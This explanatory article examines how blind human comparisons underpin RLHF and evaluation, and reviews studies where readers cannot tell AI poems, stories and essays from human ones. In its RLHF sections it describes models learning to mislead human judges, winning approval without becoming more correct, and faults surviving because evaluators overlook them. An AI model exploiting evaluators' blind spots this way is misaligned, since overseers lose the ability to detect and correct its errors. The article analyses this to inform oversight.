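# Human oversight when evaluators cannot tell AI work from expert human work

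## How blind comparisons work and why oversight relies on them

Human oversight of an AI system is people's ability to notice faults in its work and correct the system, whether by training it differently, testing it before release or rejecting its output. Much of the oversight of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, relies on people reading two answers and saying which is better. Developers train models on many of these choices, then collect more to check whether the training helped.

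All of this depends on the person being able to tell good work from bad. That was a fairly safe assumption when models wrote clumsy paragraphs. Now judges in many fields fail to tell an expert's work from a model's, and they often prefer the model's. It is unclear what a model or its developer can still learn from these judges' verdicts.

### Detection, preference and quality

"People can't tell the difference" may mean several things, and studies often fail to separate them. Detection is correctly identifying whether a person or an AI made a piece of work. Preference is which of two pieces a judge says is better. The judge can be wrong, so establishing which piece is actually better takes an independent check. This is a measure of quality that does not depend on the judge's impression, such as a test suite, a known answer, a later outcome or a formal proof.

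Suppose a tenant asks when her lease will end if she gives notice on 10 March. A housing lawyer writes, "Two months, counted from the first of the following month, so 31 May." A language model writes, "Moving is a lot to juggle! Your notice period is two months, so you're free to go on 10 May." We can check both answers independently against the lease, and under its terms the lawyer's date is right.

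One judge recognises the model's answer by its cheerful opening, but picks it anyway because she likes the friendliness. Another mistakes the lawyer's curt answer for the model's, but counts the months against the lease and correctly picks 31 May. She fails at detection but judges quality well. If the two dates are swapped and the tone stays the same, the model is right and the lawyer is wrong. A judge who goes by tone makes the same choice as before, which is now correct. Each of the three questions has two possible results, so there are eight combinations, and a judge could plausibly produce any of them.

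Oversight therefore depends on how closely evaluators' preferences match the independent check, rather than on whether they can identify AI work. A detection score is weak evidence of that match, since an editor can see that the figures in a paragraph don't add up without knowing who wrote it.

Even in a blind comparison, evaluators may recognise the human text, and this can affect which text they prefer. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) measured detection and preference separately. Its 19 annotators, who all had a background in language technology and read texts in their native language, identified the author correctly 87.6% of the time on average across 16 datasets, though accuracy was only about 50% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and Arabic dialect tweets. Ten annotators also said which texts they preferred, and chose the human one in about half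 of cases. Those who could recognise the human text tended to prefer it. On the datasets where recognition was harder, annotators chose the machine text at least two thirds of the time. The researchers suspect a social bias towards humans. With so few people per dataset, the evidence is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to record detection and preference in the same study.

Those annotators were also unusually good at detection. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that accuracy was mostly close to chance, with exceptions such as two raters of application statements who scored 97% and 99%. Detectability also depends on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues' annotators rewrote the prompts to ask for more human-like text, their own accuracy fell to 72.5%.

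### Setting up the comparison

A blind comparison is a test in which judges rate or choose between pieces of work without being told who or what made them. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, ran one using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one brief story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rewrite Queneau's plain version in the same 30 styles. Both versions of each exercise told the same story, so readers could not prefer one for its plot. Readers saw the two versions labelled "A" and "B", in random left–right order in case they favoured one side of the screen, and chose the one that fitted the style better. The instructions did not mention AI.

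Other groups of readers saw the same texts with author labels, and their choices show why authorship has to stay hidden. Without labels, readers chose GPT-4's text 55.3% of the time. With true labels, the figure dropped to 47.8%. With the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name, it rose to 61.5%. Swapping the labels moved the result by nearly 14 points, so labelled votes mix readers' opinions of the author with their opinions of the prose. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, found that a "Human Generated" label also raised the scores of rephrased, summarised and persuasive texts, even when the label was false.

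Removing a model's name does not remove its style, so most comparisons in this research are blind only to a degree. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had industry professionals compare AI work with human work. They removed model names from the filenames but did not change the files' contents, and they concede that graders may still have guessed the source. OpenAI's outputs often contained em dashes, Claude's often used the first person, and Grok's occasionally mentioned Grok.

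The designer also has to decide what answers judges can give. In a forced choice, the judge must pick one piece. With a rating scale, the judge scores each piece, say from 1 to 5. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training method described below, developers commonly train on relative choices and keep ratings as extra information. Mixed forms use a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". On a five-point version the middle point is a tie, while an eight-point version has no middle point, so the judge must favor one piece.

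Chatbot Arena (now Arena) provides good evidence for asking evaluators to choose between answers rather than rate them. On this public website, anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, declare a tie or say that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that voters met often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend in 2024. Voters had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. An "acceptable" label from 2023 therefore doesn't mean the same as one from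 a year later. Judgements about which answer is better are fairly stable, though they can be consistently wrong.

### Chance, win rates and agreement

A judge who guesses which of two texts is human and which is AI will be right half the time, so the chance level is 50%. With three candidates, it is a third. In one of Wang and colleagues' set-ups, either text could be human or machine, so there were four possible answers and the chance level was 25%. They also found that people do better when comparing a pair than when judging a single text, so accuracy figures from different set-ups aren't directly comparable.

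The number of judgments also matters. A score of 55% on 40 votes is a split of 22 to 18, which could easily happen by chance. Haverals and Martin's 55.3% had a 95% interval of 52.1% to 58.5%, which excludes the 50% expected from chance.

Ramos lists a study in which 20 language instructors had only a 28% chance of recognising a machine translation. Judges can score below chance like this because they notice a real and useful difference but attribute it to the wrong author, or because they answer "human" nearly every time.

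A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the AI's work, and it depends on how ties are counted. If a model wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 40, its win rate is 40% if only wins count, 60% if ties count as wins, and 50% if the analyst drops the ties or splits them. The best-known figure from Patwardhan and colleagues includes ties. Graders found 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, as good as or better than the human professional's. Win rates also don't show how serious a loss was, since a report with ugly formatting and a report with an invented figure each count as one loss.

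Then there is the matter of whether judges agree with each other. Raw agreement flatters them. As McHugh explains in the journal *Biochemia Medica*, the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out that raters who are only guessing will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa takes that share out:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 when the judges agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. The experts in GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time. If each had only chosen between A and B, and had chosen each equally often, p_e would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.42. For the same observed agreement, kappa is lower when both judges favor the same answer. Two judges who each accept 90% of what they read will agree on 82% of it by chance, so an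 observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only about 0.17.

Judges can have a high kappa and still be wrong. For example, two readers who are both misled by the cheerful answer about the lease will agree perfectly on 10 May.

### From a human choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a learned predictor of human preferences scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to modern neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About an hour of such choices was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The method was attractive because people can recognise behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor write down as a rule. Lambert makes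 a similar case for using it on text, arguing that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This advantage is harder to rely on when AI work passes for an expert's, because recognising the better answer may then take an expert too, and some time.

For a language model the basic procedure runs as follows.

1. The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions and has it write two answers to the same prompt.
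2. A person chooses the better answer.
3. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, the learned predictor of human preferences. It is usually a language model altered to output a single number, and the training pushes it to score the chosen answer above the rejected one.
4. The original model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

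People take part only in step 2. After that, the reward model scores answers in their place, far more of them than people could read. Lambert notes that RLHF is now one stage among several. For tasks such as mathematics, developers also use rewards from an automatic check of the answer. Human preferences matter most for tasks where no such check exists.

To turn choices into scores, developers normally use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

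P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The left side is the probability P that a judge prefers A to B, and r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding ten to both doesn't change P. Solving for the gap gives r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)). If judges split 50–50, the gap is ln(1) = 0. If 62% prefer A, the gap is ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49. In practice most pairs get very few votes, so the reward model has to learn what the winners have in common across thousands of pairs.

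An even split may mean that the two answers are equally good, in which case zero is the right gap. But the judges may also have missed an error in one answer, or half may firmly prefer A and half B. The formula returns zero in all three cases, and a gap of zero doesn't train the model to favor either answer. So when judges see no difference between a sound answer and a faulty one, their comparison doesn't teach the model to avoid the fault.

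When judges prefer the worse work, training steers the model toward it. If 62% of readers pick the incorrect 10 May answer, the reward model learns to score it about 0.49 above the correct one, and training makes similar answers more common. The score gap depends on how many readers prefer an answer, not on whether they are right.

More votes correct only some errors in human judgment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) interprets the Bradley–Terry formula as describing a noisy judge, and Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. These random errors average out as votes accumulate, but if evaluators share a preference for the wrong answer, more votes only measure that preference more precisely.

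Changing the judges may do more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, observes that who supplies the labels helps determine which distinctions a reward model can learn. Lay readers' choices between answers about leases will not reflect a point that only a lawyer would notice. Even a careful expert's choice shows only that the expert preferred one answer to the other, and both may be wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between an answer's correctness, the rating a person gives it and the score it earns in training. It found that training could raise human approval with hardly any gain in correctness.

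### The same choices as a test

Developers need human judgments for evaluation too, again because no test suite can measure how good a slide deck or a legal memo is. In GDPval, professionals from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work on 220 tasks, spending over an hour on each comparison on average. Their choices were used to calculate the models' win rates against human experts.

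Public leaderboards also use blind comparisons, with far more voters and far less time per vote. Arena uses all its votes to fit one Bradley–Terry score per model. On Arena's scale, which *RSI Arena* (2026) also uses, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes, so a 62% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 85 points. One score per model is a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a study of 1.8 million Arena votes, found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores implied, although correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard order.

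A bigger worry is what voters reward. They prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, and Arena's default leaderboard has adjusted for style since May 2025. That works for length and formatting because both can be measured, but no adjustment can correct for factual errors that voters failed to notice.

The same votes can be used both to train a model and to evaluate it. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on preferences collected by Arena. When similar judges provide both the training preferences and the later evaluation, training does not penalize a fault they overlook, and the fault does not lower the model's win rate. Finding it takes an independent check, such as running tests on code. Fields vary widely in whether they have one, and for poetry there is little to consult except other readers.

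## Poems and short fiction: lay readers and trained writers disagree

Because creative writing has no independent check, researchers who compare AI and human work mostly measure whether readers can tell who wrote a text and which text they like more. Lay readers usually can't tell, and they often like the AI's work more. Readers with professional training in writing have given different answers, though these don't always favor human writers.

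### Ten poets and ChatGPT 3.5

The best-known experiment on poetry is now dated because it used ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published it in 2024 as *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They took five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer and William Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky, leaving out each poet's ten most popular. They then asked ChatGPT for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five results, regardless of quality. Some earlier studies had let a person pick the best machine poem, so their results also depended on that person's judgment.

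In the first experiment, 1,634 people in the United States each read ten poems, five by one poet and five imitations, and judged whether a human or an AI wrote each one. Of the 16,340 judgments, 46.6% were correct. With that many judgments, the result is reliably worse than guessing, so readers must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The five poems they least often judged human were all by human poets, and ChatGPT wrote four of the five they most often judged human. More confident readers were wrong slightly more often. Experience with poetry didn't improve accuracy, but there was little experience to measure, since about 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less.

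Another 696 people rated ten poems, five by humans and five by AI, on 14 qualities such as rhythm, beauty and originality. The researchers told some of them that humans wrote every poem, told others that AI did, and told the rest nothing about authorship. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale. They also scored higher on every other quality except originality, where the difference was not significant. Readers who believed they were reading AI poems gave scores about 0.8 points lower than readers who believed they were reading human ones.

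The rating experiment used only ten poems, which is a small sample no matter how many people read them. A different ten might have produced a smaller gap. Each poem came from a different poet, so the experiment compared ChatGPT's imitations of some poets with real poems by others. The five human poems included T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", a 1915 satire of a newspaper that no longer exists, which is hard to understand without notes.

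Porter and Machery think that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. ChatGPT's poem in the style of Plath is plainly about sadness, and its poem in the style of Whitman is about the beauty of nature. When participants explained their guesses about authorship, they wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. Porter and Machery suggest that readers expect to prefer human poetry, so they attribute clear poems they enjoy to people and poems that confuse them to machines. A poem's ratings did predict whether readers thought a human wrote it. Once the analysis controlled for those ratings, AI poems were no longer more likely than human poems to be taken for human work. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody varied a poem's difficulty while keeping the rest of it the same.

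### A critic's objections, and two expert poets

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read all one hundred poems and was appalled by the fifty that ChatGPT produced. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) found hardly an original thought, metaphor or phrase in them. One was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and another began with a whole stanza of Emily Dickinson. Nearly all the rest kept to a regular beat, and most came in four-line stanzas with the same two rhyme schemes, whichever poet ChatGPT was supposed to be imitating. The imitations of Whitman rhymed, for example, although Whitman seldom did.

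Davis used that regularity to argue against the word "indistinguishable" in the paper's title. Davis's rule classifies a poem as ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88% of the time on both the AI poems and the human ones, though it misclassifies all five real Shakespeare sonnets. Davis devised it after seeing the poems, which inflates those figures, but it also correctly classified as human 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of human verse.

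So the texts did differ, but readers lacked the knowledge to use the difference. Davis expects that they would have scored very well after seeing five labelled examples of each kind, though nobody has tested this. Even without that test, a group's failure to detect AI work is evidence only about that group at that moment, and a single hint may change the result.

Better-read judges have also failed to tell AI poems from human ones, though the AI poems were better. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), experts gave a language model feedback on its poems for seven months, without retraining it, until it had its own recognisable style. Fifty humanities students and graduates then each read three of its poems and three by well-known poets. They did no better than chance, and labelled the human poems human 54% of the time. A rule about rhyme based on ChatGPT 3.5's poems may not help with poems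 like these.

Davis mostly accepts the explanation that simple poems are easier to like, and allows that preferring the cheery, shallow poem "may be perfectly reasonable", but denies that liking a poem more makes it better. Davis considers it close to an objective truth that the real Whitman poem is better than the imitation, because one could write down measurable criteria, such as richness and depth, on which it would score much higher.

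Readers were missing such things long before computers wrote verse. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), the critic I. A. Richards described giving students thirteen poems without the poets' names. In George Orwell's summary, which Davis quotes, the students praised a piece of bombast by Alfred Noyes, and one of them reported only disgust at a sonnet by John Donne. Orwell concluded that many self-described lovers of poetry can't tell good from bad. The results could also mean that some of the usual admiration for Donne's poems comes from his name, which is less flattering to the critics. A blind test removes the prejudice in favour of famous poets, along with any useful guidance their names give about which poems deserve effort.

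Expert poets may see more than lay readers do. *Human versus artificial creativity* (Holyoak, 2025) reports a very small test of GPT-5, a far later OpenAI model than ChatGPT 3.5. Keith Holyoak, a psychologist and published poet, had taken three and a half months to write "The Sifter" after hearing a dying prince's speech in a television version of *The Leopard*. Given the same speech as its prompt, GPT-5 produced a rhymed, metrical poem in seconds. Two expert poets then compared the poems without knowing which was which. Each found that the human poem used a complex form to convey a nuanced view of its theme, while GPT-5's used a simple, conventional form to express bland platitudes.

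Two judges and one pair of poems are weak evidence, since two people choosing at random would both pick the human poem one time in four. Holyoak also wrote one of the poems, chose it for the test and recruited the judges. The result is interesting mainly because the experts made the same complaint that Davis had made roughly a year and several models earlier.

### Trained writers and general readers judge the same task

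A much larger study had both kinds of reader make the same comparison with prose. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) picked 50 celebrated authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The researchers asked people and AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in each author's style, following detailed instructions about content. The human writers had trained in leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024.

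Readers saw one human passage and one AI passage, unlabeled and in random order, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. Twenty-eight readers had the master's training, and 516 were college-educated people recruited online. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

In the prompting condition, a model got the same instructions as the human writers, plus some examples. In the fine-tuning condition, the researchers first trained GPT-4o further on one author's complete works, then asked it for the passage. They did this for 30 of the authors.

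The paper reports most results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For fine-tuned text, the trained readers' odds ratio on quality was 1.87 in the AI's favour. That looks as if they chose the AI nearly twice as often as the human. They actually chose it 58% of the time, or about 1.4 times as often. The paper's ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. In a choice between two passages, each of those odds is the other turned upside down, so the division squares the simple odds:

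OR = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

Here p is the probability that a reader chooses the AI passage. With p = 0.58, the simple odds are 1.38, and their square is about 1.9. For prompted text, taking the square root of the paper's odds ratios converts its reported "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing into simple odds of about two and a half to nearly three to one, which is still a large preference.

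| Readers | AI text | AI chosen for style | AI chosen for quality | Kappa, style | Kappa, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompted | 29% | 27% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| General | Prompted | 51% | 57% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Trained | Fine-tuned | 74% | 58% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| General | Fine-tuned | 80% | 70% | 0.26 | 0.12 |

With prompting alone, trained readers chose the human passage almost three times out of four, while general readers leaned towards the AI on quality and were evenly split on style. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI. The least certain of these results is that trained readers chose the fine-tuned AI's passage 58% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%. Even the lower end of that interval is far above the 27% for prompting alone.

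With both groups of readers pooled, the fine-tuned model beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, and the difference was statistically significant for 21 of them. The model did no better for authors with more published work to train on. Training and running it cost a median of $81 per author.

The design favours the model in one respect. The human writers, who had master's degrees, were imitating another author's voice, while the model had just been fine-tuned on every book that author had published. Its lead on style is therefore less surprising than its lead on quality, and neither lead shows that it would beat the same writers working in their own voices. The design may also have favoured the humans, because the 28 trained readers wrote the human passages. They never judged their own, but they had trained in similar programmes and may have recognised and valued each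 other's habits. Any such bias did not stop them from preferring the fine-tuned model's passages.

### What a group prefers when its members disagree

General readers barely agreed with each other beyond chance in their quality judgments of prompted text (kappa of 0.08). If every reader had chosen at random, picking the AI text 57% of the time, two readers would have agreed on about 51% of the pairs. A kappa of 0.08 means they agreed on only about 55%. Two trained readers agreed on roughly three quarters of the pairs.

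General readers prefer AI prose overall, and with hundreds of readers, a 57% share is unlikely to be due to chance. But that figure is nearly useless for predicting which passage any one reader will pick, and it is weak evidence of which passages readers as a group think are good.

A win rate alone doesn't measure how much readers agree with each other. With fine-tuned text, trained readers chose the AI for quality only 58% of the time, but their kappa was 0.67, which means that two of them agreed on more than four pairs in five. They had firm, shared opinions about individual passages. General readers chose the AI 70% of the time with a kappa of 0.12, so they favored it more strongly overall but agreed much less on which pairs the AI was better.

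Low agreement might be noise from readers who skim, get bored or can't decide, and who would not repeat their answers. It might also be varied taste, with each reader consistent but different from the others. The win rate and kappa cannot distinguish these. If every reader picks the AI at random 57% of the time, the win rate will be 57% and kappa will be about zero. The results will be the same if 57% of readers always like the AI's style and 43% always dislike it. Showing everyone the same pairs a week later would tell the two groups apart, because the random readers would repeat only 51% of their choices and the readers with fixed tastes would repeat all of them.

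Chakrabarty and colleagues favour taste as the explanation for the low agreement among general readers. They had expected these readers to agree less than trained writers because people want different things from literature. Some of their data does count against pure noise. General readers split evenly on style and leaned to the AI on quality, so they were answering two different questions. Their agreement on style also rose from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.26 with the fine-tuned model, whose imitations were much closer, which wouldn't happen if they were clicking at random. Still, 0.26 is low enough that inattention could explain much of the disagreement, and the study doesn't show how much came from inattention and how much from taste.

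A larger panel averages out random carelessness in the votes, but when votes differ because tastes vary, it only gives a more precise estimate of the size of the majority, and the 43% who dislike the winning style still dislike it.

### Clichés and the reversal

Chakrabarty and colleagues point to habits that mark text as machine-made, especially clichés, to explain why trained readers rejected a model's prose but chose it after fine-tuning. Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human ones. Among the prompted passages, trained readers were much less likely to choose those with high Pangram scores, while general readers did not penalise them.

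The researchers estimated that measurable features of style, most importantly the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of this penalty in prompted text. Fine-tuning removed both the clichés and the penalty, and the share in fine-tuned text was 1.3%, too small to distinguish from zero.

Clichés therefore explain some of the penalty on prompted text, but probably only a modest part, because more than four fifths of it came from something other than the measured features. The analysis is also correlational. A better test would edit only the clichés out of prompted passages and check whether trained readers then judged them more favorably.

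The contrast between the groups fits what Porter and Machery proposed for poetry. Stock phrases are easy to read. Someone who reads a few novels a year may find them clear and pleasant, while someone with years of writing workshops behind them has seen them crossed out many times. But ease of reading can't be the whole explanation either, because general readers liked the fine-tuned passages, which imitated demanding literary authors without the clichés, more than the prompted ones.

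### Short stories and the authorship label

Lay readers have also preferred AI stories when the AI was not asked to imitate anyone. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, psychologists at Villanova University, published their experiments in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers also told each reader who had written the story, sometimes falsely.

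Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher on quality and 8% higher on engagement, and that readers rated them another 3% higher when they believed a human had written them. AI stories labeled as human-written received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). An earlier version of the paper, *Bot or not*, found the same pattern with 1,498 readers.

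A further 905 people each read one human story and one AI story on the same theme and tried to tell which was the AI's. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Readers who said they knew a lot about fiction did no better than the rest, but those who said they knew a lot about AI did. This suggests that the latter had learned to recognize patterns in AI writing, much as Davis had learned ChatGPT's rhyme schemes.

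Three stories on each side is again very few. If one of the human stories happened to be dull, having over a thousand readers would not correct for that. The problem is worse in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), where twenty readers slightly preferred two stories by ChatGPT-4o to one by Alberto Moravia, a major Italian novelist. This result is stronger evidence about that story than about Moravia's writing in general.

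*I, ChatGPT* avoids the problem and reaches a different result. Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) collected 200 German stories, 100 by students and 100 by ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, written in response to the same 100 requests for an entertaining story. The students had 50 minutes each and no internet. Then 380 people read one story each, and the questionnaire didn't mention AI until the end.

These readers were slightly less absorbed by the AI stories. On a seven-point scale of absorption, the students' stories averaged 4.90 and ChatGPT's 4.65. The standardised difference was small (d = 0.21) and only just statistically significant. Readers enjoyed both kinds equally and found them equally novel and thought-provoking. Overall, they could not reliably tell which kind they had read, though heavy chatbot users did somewhat better.

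Appel and colleagues traced the gap in absorption to pronouns. Words such as "I", "me" and "my" made up 2.8% of the students' text and 0.2% of ChatGPT's. After the analysis adjusted for all personal pronouns, no clear difference in absorption remained. The pronouns may just be a sign that a story is told from a character's point of view, so adding "I" to a dull story might not make it more absorbing.

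Sears and Weisberg's readers found AI stories more absorbing than human ones, while Appel and colleagues' readers found them less absorbing. Sears and Weisberg's study is newer and probably benefited from a better model, but its stories were also in another language and by different human writers. Readers in an earlier experiment by Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu were also more engaged by human stories, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*. On present evidence, lay readers' taste for AI fiction varies with the stories and has probably grown as models improved.

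The effect of labels has been more consistent. Chu and Liu found that an AI label lowered a story's ratings even when a person had written it. Justin Berg of the University of Michigan and co-authors ran 16 experiments on this penalty, in which they changed the story's point of view, described the AI in more human terms and presented the text as a collaboration. Berg said in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that nothing reliably reduced the penalty. Readers who believed AI was involved found an identical text less authentic and enjoyed it less. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, also describes the bias as very hard to overcome.

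Using AI judges instead of human readers doesn't remove the bias caused by labels. Haverals and Martin found that readers changed their minds when the labels on Queneau's exercises were swapped, and they gave the same choices to a panel of language models. Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025) reports that the labels strongly biased the models too.

People's stated preferences about labelled stories may not match their behaviour. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested 654 participants with real incentives. They said they preferred a story labelled as human-written, but most spent as much time and money to read it when it was labelled as AI-written (Johnson, 2025, *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*). Readers who give a lower rating may partly be expressing disapproval of AI writing in general, while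 still wanting to know how the story ends.

### Whether "better" means more than "preferred"

Some faults in creative writing are plain errors. A story can contradict its own plot, and a sonnet can have thirteen lines. One of ChatGPT's Ginsberg imitations praises art as a beacon "that helps us to cope and to cope", a repetition that readers can recognize as a mistake whatever their taste. Imitations can also be judged by a standard that is at least partly factual, because a rhyming imitation of Whitman fails at the task even if readers enjoy it. On prompted text, trained readers agreed more about style than about quality, as we would expect if style gives them something more definite to check.

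Above that level, Davis's measurable criteria work less well, because somebody has to decide which features make a poem good. Whitman and Eliot would presumably win on a count of allusions or a score for variety of metre, but a reader who wants a clear poem for a funeral could choose different criteria. Measurable criteria make a judgment more explicit and easier to argue with, but the judgment still depends on the people who chose them.

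Agreement among experts has a similar limit. The trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study clearly shared a standard, and they didn't favour human authors, since they switched to preferring the AI's writing when it improved. This is good evidence that they were responding to something in the text, but weaker evidence that everyone else should value the same thing, because people who study in similar programmes may learn the same conventions.

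A more promising idea is to ask readers which poems they prefer after they have had time to study them. Porter and Machery suggest that studying the human poems is rewarding in a way that studying the AI poems may not be. If so, a lay reader who rereads both poems a week later, or discusses them with someone who knows Eliot, should come to like the human one more. Their ratings can't show whether this happens, because they came from people giving quick verdicts in an online survey. A preference that lasts after rereading would still be a preference, but it would be a better guide to what the poem offers.

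The results might also be different for longer works. Nearly all of this evidence comes from poems of under 30 lines and stories or passages that take a few minutes to read. Lawrence (2025), a fantasy novelist who ran a public vote on very short stories by AI and by well-known authors including Robin Hobb, thinks shorter stories are harder to tell well, and predicts that humans would win every contest between novellas. He is guessing, and as a novelist he has a stake in the answer, but a University of Maryland and Google DeepMind study of more than 50,000 AI stories gives his prediction some support. According to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, the researchers found that AI stories over-explain their themes and keep to tidy, single-track plots, while human stories leave more moral ambiguity and handle time in more complex ways. Readers are less likely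 to tire of a tidy plot in a 400-word story than in a longer one.

Sales offer a check that doesn't depend on questionnaires. Holloway notes in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* that Chakrabarty has also studied more than 14,000 self-published titles, and found that those with signs of AI generation sold less than human-authored ones. The check is imperfect because covers, prices and advertising also affect sales, and people who generate books quickly may put less work into all three. Sales are also another count of what readers choose, and buyers make that choice before they have read the book.

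Distinguishing taste from error is useful for oversight. A reader who picks the wrong end date for a lease has made a mistake and would want to be told, but preferring ChatGPT's cheerful Whitman to the real one is a matter of taste, unless the question was which poem is more like Whitman. Caring who wrote a story is not necessarily an error either. People may reasonably want to hear from someone who has lived through what they describe, though in a test of the text alone, attachment to a human author is, as Il Foglio calls it, an aesthetic prejudice.

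A developer who collects votes on creative writing has to decide whose taste the model should serve, and collecting more votes won't settle that. For prompted prose, a panel of general readers would have judged the models' writing slightly better than trained writers' work, while a panel of trained writers would have judged it much worse. A greeting card company might sensibly ask general readers, and a literary magazine might ask trained writers.

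## Student essays and application statements: when good writing stops being evidence

An examiner reads a student's essay to learn about the student. Someone who didn't understand inflation used to find it hard to write a clear, accurate essay about it, so a good essay was evidence of understanding. Admissions committees reason similarly about personal statements, the short essays in which applicants explain their motives and experience.

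The strength of this evidence depends on how often people who lack the understanding also hand in good essays. Bayes' rule puts it in terms of odds:

odds(understands, given a good essay) = odds(understands) × P(good essay | understands) / P(good essay | does not understand)

Suppose that 50 students in a class of 100 understand the topic. Forty of them write a good essay, and so do ten of the other 50. Students who understand are then four times as likely to hand in a good essay (0.8 / 0.2), and they account for 80% of the good essays. Now let half of the students who don't understand hand in a chatbot's essay, which is good 80% of the time. The 50 students who don't understand now hand in 25 good essays instead of ten, so the ratio falls from 4 to 1.6 and the 80% falls to 62%. If all 50 use the chatbot, the ratio is 1, and the marker can't use a good essay to infer whether its author understands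 the topic. In this example the marker always judges the essays correctly, and only the inference about the students fails.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, measured both the quality of students' essays and their understanding of the topic. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen group could use AI, and graders rated that group's essays 0.34 standard deviations higher. A week later, everyone wrote another essay on the same topic without help, and the students who had let AI do the work the first time no longer received higher ratings.

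That last result probably rests on about seven students, because only 9% of the AI users worked this way. Most users asked the chatbot to explain things, and they seem to have learned from it. Across all the students with access to AI, the unaided essays were 0.24 standard deviations better than those of students without access. So an essay written with AI isn't evidence of ignorance either. A marker who sees only the first essay can't tell which kind of student wrote it.

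### How often readers notice

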